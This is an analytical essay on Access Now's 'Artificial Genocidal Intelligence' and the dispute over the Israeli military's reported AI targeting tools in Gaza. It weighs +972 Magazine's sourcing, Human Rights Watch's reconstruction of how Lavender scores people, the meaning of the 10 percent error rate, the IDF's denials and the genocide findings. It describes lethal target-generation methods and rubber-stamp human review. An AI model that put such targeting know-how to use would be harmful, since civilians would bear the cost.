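# Access Now's "Artificial Genocidal Intelligence" and the dispute over Israel's AI targeting in Gaza

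## Israel's targeting systems and what journalists reported about them

Access Now's *Artificial Genocidal Intelligence* is a May 2024 article about the software that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reportedly used to find targets in the Gaza Strip. Access Now, a digital rights group, argued that these systems automate abuses and that governments must ban them. Its description of the systems relied largely on two investigations by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call. The IDF rejects the central claims of both investigations.

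Israeli and Palestinian journalists started +972 Magazine, an English-language site, in 2010. According to +972 Magazine's *Our story*, the non-profit behind it has also co-published Local Call, a Hebrew site, since 2014. Both outlets cover the war as open opponents of Israel's occupation of Palestinian territory.

The war began on 7 October 2023, when fighters led by Hamas, the Islamist movement that ruled Gaza, broke through the Israeli border barrier, killed around 1,200 people and abducted about 240. Israel began its operation in Gaza the same day, according to *Attack and revenge* (2023), an account of the first two months by the Warsaw research institute OSW.

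### How a military prepares a strike

Noah Sylvia, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, described the usual targeting sequence in RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*. It starts with drone and satellite pictures, intercepted calls and phone data. Israel collects far more of this in Gaza than people could review, so software sorts it. An analyst then searches the sorted material for someone or something to attack. The target goes either into a "target bank" for a later strike or straight to planners, who choose the weapon, time and place. They also estimate the collateral damage, meaning the expected harm to civilians. A military lawyer traditionally advises at this stage. A commander then approves or rejects the strike. After a strike, analysts should check whether it hit the intended target and who else died.

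The IDF (2024) describes much the same sequence in a paper on its own procedures, last updated in October 2026. Its rules require a trained human analyst to identify each target and an authorised intelligence officer to approve it. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after weighing the military advantage and the civilian harm of that attack. The dispute is over whether officers followed these rules in the autumn of 2023.

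Four rules of the law of war apply to the sequence. Distinction requires attackers to target only fighters and military objectives, never civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with its expected military advantage. Precautions require attackers to take feasible steps to limit civilian harm, for instance when choosing when to strike and which weapons to use. Under the presumption of civilian status, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, so the attacker has to establish that the person is not a civilian.

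A strike has to satisfy all of these legal rules, including distinction and proportionality. Human Rights Watch, which published a technical and legal analysis of the Israeli tools in September 2024, notes that the law does not forbid attacking a military commander at home. The attack can still be unlawful if it kills too many of the neighbours. Software that identifies people correctly would therefore help with distinction, but it would not establish that a strike is proportionate.

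Sylvia (2025), in *The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza*, classes Israel's targeting tools as decision-support systems, meaning software that informs or recommends a decision that a person formally makes. The tools do not fire weapons themselves. An autonomous weapon system, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Human Rights Watch, which has long campaigned for a treaty against autonomous weapons, agrees that the Israeli tools are not autonomous weapons.

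### The Gospel

In earlier wars, the Israeli air force ran out of known targets within weeks. Israel announced a targeting directorate in 2019 to build up a bank of targets before the next war, as Sylvia explained in an earlier commentary for RUSI. One tool that came out of this effort, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), suggests buildings and other physical objects as possible military targets. The IDF says it first used the Gospel in a 2021 operation.

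+972 Magazine published Abraham's first investigation, *‘A mass assassination factory’*, on 30 November 2023. It drew on interviews with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, Palestinian testimony and IDF statements. The article cited Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff, who had told an interviewer that the military once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in 2021 "the machine" produced 100 a day. On 2 November 2023 the IDF publicly credited the Gospel with producing targets at a fast pace. It later said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, or about 430 a day. In the 2014 war it struck at most 6,231 in 51 days, about 120 a day.

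That comparison does not show that software caused the increase, since the IDF had also changed what it was willing to bomb. +972 Magazine divided the targets into ordinary military targets (such as rocket launchers), tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", meaning high-rises and public buildings. By the IDF's count, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it hit in the first five days were power targets. Intelligence sources who had worked on such strikes in earlier operations said the strikes were meant to shock civilians into pressuring Hamas. Omer Tishler, the air force's chief of staff, told reporters that all of these attacks had a legitimate military target, but also that the air force had attacked whole neighbourhoods on a large scale and not surgically.

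The sources said fairly little about the Gospel itself. They said it recommends targets, including the homes of suspected Hamas or Islamic Jihad members, and that a person reviews each one but need not spend long on it. One man who had worked in the targeting directorate said the military judged its staff by how many targets they produced.

Five of the sources said that each target file for a private home listed the number of civilians a strike would probably kill. Commanders then set a general ceiling on expected civilian deaths. Under the directive "Collateral Damage 5", officers could act on every file that listed five or fewer. If this is right, the person who set the ceiling released whole batches of targets at once, and the files already listed the expected deaths.

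By late November, authorities in Hamas-run Gaza had counted about 14,800 Palestinian dead, including about 10,000 women and children. +972 Magazine reported that these figures were close to Israeli estimates. The Gaza count does not separate fighters from civilians, and nobody has published which deaths followed from the Gospel's recommendations.

In the earlier RUSI piece, Sylvia thought it unlikely that any military would trust one program to weigh many kinds of data, produce a finished target and estimate the casualties. He thought it more likely that the software flagged areas of interest and people created the targets. In July 2024 he wrote that the reporting on Lavender had challenged many such assumptions, though he still regarded the facts as contested.

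### Lavender, and how it probably works

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), published on 3 April 2024, covers the targeting of people rather than buildings. It relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the current war and had first-hand involvement in using AI to generate targets. A copy of the Guardian's report at Ednews shows that the newspaper received the same six accounts in advance and based its story on them, so its report adds no new witnesses.

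Some of what is known about Abraham's sources in general suggests that they are candid. In *+972 and Local Call*, an article from GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, he described some who believe they took part in crimes and want Israelis to know, and others who see nothing wrong in what they did and simply talk. The six officers also had mixed views. Several were appalled, while one defended the reliance on Lavender as a reasonable use of scarce time.

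The six officers said a change in policy created the need for Lavender. Before the war, the IDF approved strikes on people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and only after a long check of each case. After 7 October, it made every member of Hamas's military wing a target regardless of rank, including junior members Israel had not routinely tracked. Four of the officers said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The IDF denies that any such kill list exists and calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

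Nobody outside the Israeli military has examined the program. Human Rights Watch reconstructed its workings from press reports and from two documents that do not name it. One is a February 2023 presentation by the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, about a tool for "finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes that this tool is either Lavender or another built on the same technology. The other is a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, the unit's commander, who described a very similar "target machine". Put together, the steps are these:

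1. The military supplies data on people whom it already suspects of belonging to an armed group. They are the "positive" examples. (Inferred from the presentation.)
2. It adds data on the wider population without labels. The method is called positive-unlabeled learning, because the algorithm gets confirmed examples of one kind only. (Also from the presentation.)
3. The algorithm looks for features that the suspects share. Sariel's examples include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones or addresses often. (Inferred from the book; the features Lavender really uses are not public.)
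4. The program scores almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how strongly they show those features. (From Abraham's officers.)
5. Officers choose a threshold, and a person who scores above it becomes a possible target. (From the presentation and from Abraham's officers.)

The third and fourth steps have some further support. According to The Jerusalem Post, three people familiar with the systems told the Washington Post that Lavender dates from 2020, scores people this way and feeds its estimates into the Gospel. They too were anonymous, and it is unclear whether any of them had also spoken to Abraham.

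The unlabelled group contains both civilians and unidentified militants, so the algorithm never gets a set of confirmed civilians to compare the suspects with. A high score means that a person resembles the people on the first list, so the scores depend on who was on it. One source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, told Abraham that the list included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. Resembling a civil defence worker would then raise a person's score. The IDF's own rules allow attacks on members of an organised armed group and on people who take direct part in hostilities, and a civil defence job does not put a person in either category.

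A weak method like this might still help an analyst decide whose file to open next. Human Rights Watch objects to using it as a basis for attack, because that creates a presumption that someone is a lawful target, when the law requires attackers to presume that the person is a civilian.

Lowering Lavender's threshold for marking someone as a militant adds people whom the program rates as less likely to be one. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days when targets ran short, "we attacked at a lower threshold." He said that the list peaked at 37,000 people and that the number kept changing with the definition of a Hamas operative. That peak is about 1.6 percent of Gaza's 2.3 million people. It is also more than the roughly 30,000 members whom Israel attributed to Hamas there, although Lavender also covered Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group.

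### From a score to a bombed house

The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand. They found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas, and the military then gave sweeping approval to use the lists. The 10 percent error rate that critics cite refers to mistakes about affiliation, not to the number of bystanders killed.

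After that, according to the sources, officers did not have to look at the raw intelligence behind a junior target. They only confirmed that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks, which they could do by listening to a voice. The widely quoted figure of 20 seconds per target comes from B., who was describing his own work. He said he handled dozens of targets a day and added nothing except a stamp of approval. Confirming that the target was male could not catch a civilian man whom Lavender had marked by mistake. B. said most of Lavender's errors were of this kind, typically because a militant had given his phone to a son or brother. The IDF says an analyst must independently examine every target.

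The officers' timelines are hard to reconcile. One officer, E., said that mass bombing of junior militants lasted only for the first week or two and stopped mainly to save munitions. Yet the blanket approval reportedly came at about two weeks, and another source said that the tracking list grew to include everyone marked by Lavender only some weeks later, after ground troops had entered Gaza. The officers may have seen different parts of the operation. It is unclear how long the practice lasted or how many strikes resulted from it.

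Where's Daddy? reportedly helps the military find marked people by alerting an operator when one of them enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the IDF uses a tool with this function, which makes it one of the better-supported parts of the reporting. It could not confirm any other technical details, and it warned that phone location is too imprecise to show that a given person is in a given house. One of Abraham's sources said he once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the pace of attacks had dropped.

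The sources said the IDF preferred to hit people at home because they were easier to find there. Three sources said the army used only unguided bombs on junior targets, to save expensive bombs, and such a bomb typically brought down the whole house.

One source said that in the first weeks officers could accept up to 20 civilian deaths for each junior target; another said 15. B. recalled that the limit fell to five after a week and later rose again. The numbers were far higher for senior commanders. B. said officers knew that a strike on a battalion commander on 2 December would kill over 100 civilians. Another source said that about 300 civilian deaths were approved for the 17 October strike on Ayman Nofal, a brigade commander.

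US forces had earlier used numerical limits on expected civilian deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan. A US general who served in the campaign against Islamic State told a magazine that the limit for a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero. A strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of US Central Command. The Israeli officers described a high limit that applied to every junior suspect, without anyone weighing the individual case. That is hard to reconcile with proportionality, and the IDF denies that it happened.

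Applying the limits also depended on an estimate of how many people were inside. According to Abraham's sources, software took the number of residents before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left. If a house normally held ten people and half the area had evacuated, the software would estimate five. A strike on that house would then fall within a limit of five, even if all ten had stayed or displaced relatives had moved in. One source recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it.

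Hours could also pass between the alert and the strike. One officer described a target who was at home at 8 p.m. but had left by the time the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m., with two other families with children inside. Three sources said they had witnessed a strike on a home where the target turned out to be absent. In previous wars, intelligence staff checked afterwards who had died, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. The sources said the military dropped this step for junior targets marked by Lavender to save time, so they did not know how many civilians a strike had killed or whether it had killed the target.

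## Access Now's argument that the systems must be banned

Access Now published its article about a month after Abraham's Lavender investigation. It is a short piece of advocacy with no new reporting on the targeting systems. In its strongest form, its reasoning goes like this:

1. The AI danger in war today comes from fairly ordinary surveillance software. Runaway "killer robots" are a distraction from it.
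2. Software that generates targets is predictive policing carried into war.
3. It harms people when it fails, because it runs on flawed data and makes predictions that nobody can properly verify.
4. It also harms people when it works as intended, because it reduces them to data points and speeds up the killing.
5. It lets the people who use it shed responsibility behind an appearance of objectivity.
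6. So there is no humane way to use such systems, and governments must ban them.

Access Now objects to the software even when it makes no errors, so a military's promise to improve it would not satisfy the group.

### Surveillance software and killer robots

Access Now sorts the AI tools that Israel has used in Gaza into three categories. The first is autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, such as armed quadcopters, "suicide drones" and automated gun turrets on the border. The second is facial recognition, which the military reportedly used to catalogue Palestinians' faces without their consent. The third is target generation systems, namely the Gospel, Where's Daddy? and Lavender. Campaigns to ban autonomous weapons already exist, and Access Now wants the other two categories to get more attention.

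Access Now's classification is a bit loose, because it describes the quadcopters as remote-controlled, which means a person flies them. But its main point holds up. Human Rights Watch thinks the targeting tools raise problems similar to those of autonomous weapons, because people cannot check how the tools work and tend to trust them too much.

The word "ordinary" describes the algorithm better than the data. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about their legal and technical study of Lavender, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) say Israel's control of Gaza lets it collect phone locations, video surveillance, payment records, drone footage and even information on family relations. Few governments hold that much data on a whole population. This helps explain why Access Now wants to abolish the surveillance infrastructure as well as the targeting software. It has no bearing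 on whether more advanced AI is also dangerous, a concern Access Now dismisses as doomsday talk without arguing the point.

### Is target generation a kind of predictive policing?

Police forces use predictive policing software to forecast who will commit crimes or where crimes will happen. Access Now cites its use to predict which children might commit a crime or belong to a gang, and to decide where to send extra officers. The group regards Lavender and the Gospel as the extreme end of the same technology.

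Access Now supports its claim about unreliable predictions by pointing to failures at predicting "potential future criminality". Those failures do not show that software cannot detect a current member of Hamas. Membership of an armed group is a present fact, at least in clear cases, whereas a forecast of crime has no fact yet to match because the person may never commit one.

The law also treats policing and war differently. Police may not punish people for what they will probably do, but the law of war allows an army to attack fighters because they belong to the enemy's forces. Every army therefore has to judge who belongs to those forces, whether or not it uses software.

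Access Now's example of gang membership is a much closer match, because the software also infers a person's current status from their associations. The starting data are doubtful in a similar way, since police records show whom officers arrested rather than who committed crimes, and Lavender's starting list reportedly showed whom Israel suspected. Human Rights Watch adds that predictive policing undermines the presumption of innocence much as Lavender undermines the presumption of civilian status.

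Membership can also be unclear. One of Abraham's sources asked whether a man who helps Hamas without pay, or who has left it, counts as an operative. Software using old phone records could easily mistake a former member for a current one. So the comparison helps explain how this kind of software can go wrong, but it doesn't show how often Lavender did.

### Flawed data and the 10 percent error rate

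Access Now says Lavender made mistakes because its training data included civilians. But one of its examples is that the program marked people who only shared a name with a militant. That looks like a failure to match records to the right person, which the training data would not explain. Abraham reported the training data and the mistaken identities as separate problems.

Some evidence of bad data comes from outside Abraham's reporting. According to the NZ Herald, two former senior military leaders described an internal audit that found some of the military's Arabic-language AI tools misinterpreted key slang words. It is not clear whether Lavender used data from any of those tools.

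The 10 percent error rate, the best-known number in Access Now's case, is ambiguous. If it means that 10 percent of the people Lavender marked were marked wrongly, then 3,700 of the 37,000 people marked at the peak were errors.

Suppose instead that Lavender wrongly marked 10 percent of all non-members. Take a hypothetical population of 1,000,000 with 30,000 members, and suppose the program catches 90 percent of the members:

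| | Members | Non-members | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 27,000 | 97,000 | 124,000 |
| Not marked | 3,000 | 873,000 | 876,000 |
| Total | 30,000 | 970,000 | 1,000,000 |

Now 97,000 of the 124,000 marked people, or 78 percent, are not members. The share is this high because non-members outnumber members by about 32 to 1, so even a small error rate among non-members means many people are wrongly marked.

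Abraham's reporting supports the reading that gives 3,700, because the hand-checked sample reportedly came from people Lavender had already marked. The other reading, that Lavender wrongly marked 10 percent of Gaza's non-members, can't be right because it would have put well over 200,000 people on the list, far above the reported peak.

The figure of 3,700 is still shaky, and sampling error is the least of the reasons. (With a sample of 300, say, the margin would be about three percentage points either way.) Some bigger problems:

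- The threshold reportedly moved, and a sample taken at one threshold does not give the error rate at a lower one. Nobody has published the threshold for the sample or for the peak.
- "Affiliated with Hamas" is broader than "a fighter". If the checkers counted a police officer on the Hamas payroll as affiliated, they would have scored a civilian as a correct result.
- The check may have missed errors that arose later, for example when a correctly identified militant gave his phone to a relative.

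The hardest problem is the lack of ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of who was a member. The staff could compare Lavender's selections only with other intelligence, some of which probably came from the same surveillance. A misleading phone record that led Lavender to select someone wrongly could also have misled the person checking the selection. The sample therefore measured how often analysts agreed with Lavender's selections.

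Access Now says there is no robust way to test such systems. That is a little too strong, since a random check by hand could have exposed a very bad program. But such a check could not establish that 90 percent of the marked people were lawful targets.

### Harm when the systems work as intended

Access Now quotes an IDF remark, "right now we're focused on what causes maximum damage," as evidence that the systems work as intended. IDF spokesman Daniel Hagari made the remark at a briefing for Israeli military correspondents on 10 October 2023. In a clarification that December, the IDF (2023) confirmed the words "maximum damage" but said he meant damage to Hamas's military apparatus. It said Israel had been selective about which Hamas targets to hit in earlier wars but now wanted to hit as many as possible.

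The IDF also denied that Hagari said "The emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy", a harsher version that Common Dreams, a US news site, attributed to the Israeli newspaper Haaretz. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman relied on that version when she argued that the case for AI targeting had shifted from precision to faster destruction. Access Now used wording much closer to what the IDF accepts.

The IDF's explanation came eleven weeks after the briefing, and it is not entirely convincing. The evening before the remark, Hagari had said that "every being left in Gaza" would understand the consequences of starting a war, according to the military's own record of that evening's briefing (IDF, 2023). Still, the IDF did not mention AI in its account of the "maximum damage" remark, and Hagari spoke more than a week before the reported approval to use Lavender's lists wholesale. The quotation is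 therefore weak evidence of what anyone designed the software to do. But even on the IDF's reading, it shows that the military wanted far more targets, which these tools provided.

The officers Abraham interviewed give the argument better support. One of them, A., said a typical house would hold one Hamas member and ten civilians, most of them women and children. A strike on that house would kill mostly civilians even if Lavender had identified the man correctly. UN figures that Abraham cites are consistent with this. In the first month, 6,120 of the dead, more than half of the total, came from 1,340 families. The figures do not show which of the strikes that killed them began with Lavender.

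But this harm also depended on commanders' choices. If they had set the limit on expected civilian deaths at zero, the same correct identification would not have led to a strike on a house full of people.

Access Now's deeper objection is that reducing people to statistics violates their dignity. Human Rights Watch makes the related but more testable claim that reducing people to data points, which it calls digital dehumanization, may make it easier to decide to harm them and to carry out the harm. B., the senior officer among Abraham's sources, described something similar: "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." He said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

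B. meant this partly as a defence of the software, and he has a point. A grieving soldier may well choose targets worse than a program does. A target file that an analyst writes by hand also turns a person into data, so dehumanization cannot be the only difference between the two methods. Lavender seems to have increased the number of targets and replaced reasons that another officer could dispute with a score.

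### Who is responsible

Access Now says the systems "effectively" offload human responsibility for decisions about life and death. This has decent support as a description of how officers felt and behaved. One of Abraham's sources described the protocol for uncertain cases: "you know that statistically it's fine. So you go for it." According to the NZ Herald, a former senior military official said reports to senior leaders did not show whether a finding came from an analyst or from AI. Without that information, leaders would have struggled to judge the finding, and investigators would struggle to trace a mistake.

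Legal responsibility still rests with people, not the software. After the Lavender story, experts in international law and AI warfare told +972 Magazine that the killing resulted from concerted human decisions. People chose the training data, moved the threshold and set the limits on civilian deaths. Access Now seems to agree, since it accuses Israel of hiding a campaign of destruction behind a "veneer of algorithmic objectivity", which implies that people are responsible for it. There is a separate dispute over whether the officers who approved strikes had any real chance to reject a target.

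### Does "no humane use" follow?

Access Now concludes that there is "no ethical or humane way" to use systems such as Where's Daddy? or Lavender. Its evidence comes only from the Israeli military's campaign in Gaza, under unusually permissive rules. That evidence can show that this use was inhumane, but not that every use would be.

Abraham's reporting includes a partial counterexample. His sources said that before the sweeping approval, the military used Lavender's lists only as an auxiliary tool, and an analyst can use a score that way without treating it as an order. Where's Daddy? could in principle alert an operator when a man has left his family, although A. said the system was built to look for people at home.

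Human Rights Watch describes another tool, which tracks mobile phones to estimate how many people have left each of 620 blocks in Gaza. Commanders could use such a tool to avoid crowded areas, but Human Rights Watch worries that the location data are too crude, especially after Israel cut the power lines, and that commanders could wrongly conclude that an area was empty. Better data would partly answer that objection. RUSI notes that software that sorts raw intelligence can also prevent errors that tired analysts would make.

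Access Now can defend a total ban in two ways. The first is to argue from dignity alone that nobody should score a population for possible attack, however accurate the scores are. That argument needs no evidence from Gaza, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks a correctly identified fighter is a legitimate target. It also fits the Gospel poorly, because that system marks buildings, and Access Now leaves it out of the sentence about "no humane way".

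The other defence is that militaries may abandon rules allowing only careful use when a war starts. This practical argument is probably stronger, though Access Now does not spell it out. If Abraham's sources are right, Lavender went from an auxiliary tool to a source of near-automatic targets in about two weeks, because a frightened and angry military wanted more people to attack. That is a serious reason for a ban, but one case is limited evidence for a prediction about how institutions behave.

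### The charge of genocide

The 1948 Genocide Convention defines genocide as any of five acts, such as killing members of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, committed with intent to destroy that group, in whole or in part, as such. A very high death toll is not enough by itself to establish genocide. An army can commit war crimes, such as disproportionate attacks, without intending to destroy a group.

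Access Now puts "genocidal" in its title and "automating genocide" in a heading, but it does not argue the legal case. It does not discuss the Genocide Convention or set out evidence of leaders' intent. It writes of the technology's "even genocidal" impact, although genocide is distinguished from other crimes by intent, not impact. It uses the more cautious phrase "alleged atrocity crimes" when discussing the companies that supplied technology.

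The reporting on Lavender does not settle the question of intent either. Officers who accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant knew they would kill civilians, but this does not show that they aimed to destroy Palestinians as a group. A defender of Israel could add that a military with that aim would have little need for a program to pick out Hamas members. One reply comes from D., an officer quoted by Abraham, who said that when the policy is permissive enough, the official link between each target and Hamas "loses all meaning".

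A commission of inquiry has since made the legal argument, concluding in September 2025 that Israel was committing genocide in Gaza. Its three members are independent experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council, and Israel called their report "distorted and false", according to WBHM's *A UN inquiry accuses Israel of genocide in Gaza*. In October, the commission's chair told a General Assembly committee that Israel had committed four genocidal acts and that its leaders had incited genocide, according to UN News' *Israel responsible for four genocidal acts in Gaza* (2025).

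On 26 October 2026 the commission reported that the genocide had continued after the October 2025 ceasefire. It again found an intent to destroy the Palestinians in Gaza in whole or in part. The report covers violations against Palestinian children up to September 2026, according to Reuters' *UN inquiry says Israel kept committing genocide in Gaza after truce* (2026). Israel dismissed it as part of a "misinformation campaign". The commission's findings carry weight because they come from official investigators, but they are not a court judgment.

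The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, has not decided the genocide case that South Africa brought against Israel in December 2023, though it issued binding interim orders in 2024. South Africa's next written argument is due in November 2027 and Israel's in May 2029, according to allAfrica's *Israel Has Until 2029 to Answer South Africa's Genocide Case* (2026), so a final judgment is years away. In August 2026, South Africa submitted a filing accusing Israel of failing to comply with the court's orders, Jeles (2026) reported for Syria's state news agency in *South Africa submits filing to ICJ over Israel's non-compliance with its rulings*.

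The standard of proof for genocide may be shifting. Israel National News' *The Genocide Case against Israel just became impossible to defend* (2026), an opinion piece from 27 November, complains that under a new ICJ ruling genocide no longer has to be "visible and countable". That summary is hostile, and it is too early to know how the ruling will affect Israel's case.

### Leaders' intent and AI's means

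In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, published in +972 Magazine on 30 November 2026, Ben Daniel tries to connect the software to the charge of genocide more directly than Access Now did. He argues that Israel's leaders intended genocide and that AI gave them the means to commit it. As evidence of intent, he cites public statements by the prime minister, the president and cabinet ministers.

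He opens with a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war, as the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth later described it. Herzi Halevi, then the military's chief of staff, said the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000, and Halevi answered that the army did not have that many approved targets. "I don't care about targets," Netanyahu reportedly said. "Bring down buildings."

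This account of responsibility is clearer than Access Now's because it does not require the software to have a purpose of its own. Ben Daniel also has a good answer to the claim that precise technology makes war more humane. A system can make each strike more accurate and still increase deaths by making many more strikes possible. He says this happened before, when Israeli bombs became more accurate and the number of unintended victims grew. Since the law of war examines attacks one at a time, thousands of separately approved strikes can look lawful while nobody judges their total effect.

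Ben Daniel's claim that the killing could not have reached this scale without AI is harder to accept. The cabinet story partly counts against it, because a government that does not care about targets can flatten buildings without a program to list them. Abraham's sources also said that by April 2024 the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets to bomb at home. The death toll was then a little over 30,000. Ben Daniel himself cites Gaza Health Ministry figures of more than 72,000 dead by February 2026. Some of the deaths recorded later will have happened earlier, and the military may have gone on using AI in other ways. Still, it seems likely that more than half of the deaths came after the army had largely ended the practice he calls the defining feature of the genocide.

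His claim that AI made mass bombing look like thousands of legally defensible decisions is more persuasive. Halevi's reported answer suggests that the army still wanted an approved target for each strike, and software that produced targets quickly would have removed that obstacle. If so, banning such software would make a bombing campaign like this one harder to justify internally, though a determined government could still carry it out.

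## The Israeli military's denials and the dispute over human control

The IDF defends the targeting tools most fully in its June 2024 paper, which it updated in October 2026, weeks after a new documentary revived the accusations. In the paper, the IDF says it is "completely false" that the tools select targets autonomously or that the military uses them for strikes that break international law.

Under the rules in the paper, an analyst, an intelligence officer and a commander must each make their own decision before a strike. The analyst must examine the sources behind any suggestion from the Gospel, and being listed in Lavender is not enough to make someone a target. Commanders must assess proportionality for each strike and may not approve strikes by category. The IDF adds that the tools reduce mistakes by bringing relevant intelligence to the analyst's attention.

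In an earlier reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 presentation in which Unit 8200's head of data science described a tool for finding new operatives. The June 2024 paper does not repeat the denial, and instead makes the more defensible claim that the tools do not select targets on their own.

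### Civilian harm estimates and Hamas's tactics

Defenders of the IDF say critics misread its estimates of civilian deaths. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* quotes Matías Rott, a cyber intelligence expert, who says software estimates can help a planner compare strikes from different directions. A bomb that hits one side of a building might damage the house next door, while a bomb from another direction might face open ground. Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, cites a reserve officer who helped develop the IDF's method. She says its purpose was to reduce casualties by changing the weapon, warning residents or cancelling the strike.

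Estimating how many civilians a strike will kill is not evidence of wanting to kill them, and the law requires commanders to consider expected harm. But an estimate protects civilians only if it is roughly accurate and the limit on expected deaths is low enough to stop some strikes. For example, a commander allowed to accept 20 civilian deaths can still approve a strike accurately estimated to kill 15.

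Accuracy is also in doubt. In a response to the New York Times, the IDF (2025) did not deny that it sometimes used a whole neighbourhood's evacuation rate to estimate how many people were at risk, though it called the criticism partial and flawed. It conceded that officers could not use some of the better methods in certain phases of the war, but said this did not break the law.

The IDF blames much of the harm on Hamas, which it accuses of placing fighters, weapons and tunnels among civilians. *'NAZA' puts the IDF on trial over Gaza* (Hazut, 2026) makes the same argument against the documentary, though Hazut had seen only excerpts. Hamas's use of civilian areas probably explains much of the death toll, since an army can hardly bomb a tunnel under an apartment block without endangering the residents. It explains less about the reported strikes on junior militants at home, who would be among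 civilians because they live with their families. RUSI notes that Hamas's violations do not release Israel from its legal duties.

### What the denials answer

The debate runs together three questions:

- Did software choose targets without a person deciding?
- Did the people who reviewed its recommendations have enough time and information to reject the bad ones?
- Did officers follow the written rules in practice?

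There is little dispute about autonomy. Abraham's sources said a person approved each target, but they complained that the approval had become a formality. An officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that a target is male has formally made a human decision, so the IDF's statement that people make every decision could be true even if everything B. said is too.

The IDF mostly responds to claims about the quality of review by citing its rules. Elliott, a war crimes researcher, noticed in *Expedient or Reckless?* that its reply to the Guardian did not explicitly deny the claim of 20-second reviews. He thinks the two accounts are largely compatible, because the IDF describes how the process is supposed to work and the sources describe what officers did with the tools in the first weeks. Cox, a former military lawyer, objected in the comments that Elliott had treated anonymous claims as established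 fact. The objection is fair, because although Elliott's explanation fits the testimony, a few officers may also have generalised from their own experience.

The New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped select and vet targets, according to Country News' *Israel loosened rules at start of Gaza war*. It reported in December 2024 that some units treated a listing in Lavender as enough to confirm that a man was a militant. The IDF replied that only three officers had said so, that it knew of none doing this, and that any such cases would breach its protocols.

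Three is a small number, but it seems more significant compared with the 25 or so who had worked on targets. The claim also suggests that practice varied between units, which might explain why Abraham's sources gave conflicting timelines. Because all these people are anonymous, some of the three may also have been Abraham's sources.

### How long would the reviews take?

Suppose officers spent 20 seconds on each of the 37,000 people Lavender reportedly marked at its peak:

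37,000 × 20 seconds = 740,000 seconds ≈ 206 hours

Ten officers could finish that in two long days. At half an hour per person, the work would take 18,500 hours, or about a month for fifty analysts working 12-hour days. So the length of the list did not force the military into cursory checks. It could have done the longer ones if it had been willing to wait and spare the analysts.

This is only an illustration. The 20-second figure comes from one officer describing his own work, and nobody has shown that officers reviewed all 37,000 names. The IDF denies that Lavender is a list of approved targets.

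The IDF would also say that more checks follow the analyst's. In i24NEWS's *‘NAZA’ documentary misrepresents Gaza targeting process* (2026), a military official divides the process into seven stages, which include verification of the analyst's work by a separate intelligence officer and a last check of new surveillance or intelligence just before the strike.

These stages could prevent many deaths, for instance if planners choose a smaller bomb or a better time of day. They offer less protection against mistaken identity. Planners and lawyers presumably rely on the intelligence staff's judgment that the man is a militant, so the second officer's check is the main safeguard against an analyst's mistake.

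Elliott also doubts that the lawyers could keep up. The air force announced 3,600 targets in about the first 100 hours, and he guesses that ten lawyers were reviewing them at once, which leaves each lawyer about 17 minutes per target. But Zlochin says around 100 lawyers were available within hours of the Hamas attack. If half of them were working at once, each had more than 80 minutes per target. Cox adds that not every file needs a lawyer, and officers had probably prepared many of the early targets before the war. The time per target depends largely on a guess about how many lawyers were working, and these figures predate the reported approval to use Lavender's lists wholesale.

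### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, even when other evidence contradicts it. RUSI thinks this bias probably contributed to the hurried reviews, along with fatigue and pressure to produce targets. B.'s remark that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a grieving soldier fits this explanation.

But the testimony cannot establish whether officers relied on the machine because of bias or because of orders. Abraham's sources said that superiors told officers they could skip the raw intelligence. An officer who does so is following a policy, whatever he thinks of the machine.

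The remedy depends on whether policy or bias was to blame. An order to examine every case properly might be enough if the problem was policy. But if it was bias, officers would go on approving wrong names even with time to look, and the IDF's rule of independent examination would protect people less than it seems to. A military could test for bias by slipping known errors into the queue and counting how many the analysts catch.

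The share of recommendations that officers rejected would be a rougher guide, but the IDF has not published it, according to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA* (2026). A low rejection rate could mean either that the tool was good or that reviewers were passive. If the tool was wrong about one person in ten, a rate near zero would mean that officers approved most of its errors.

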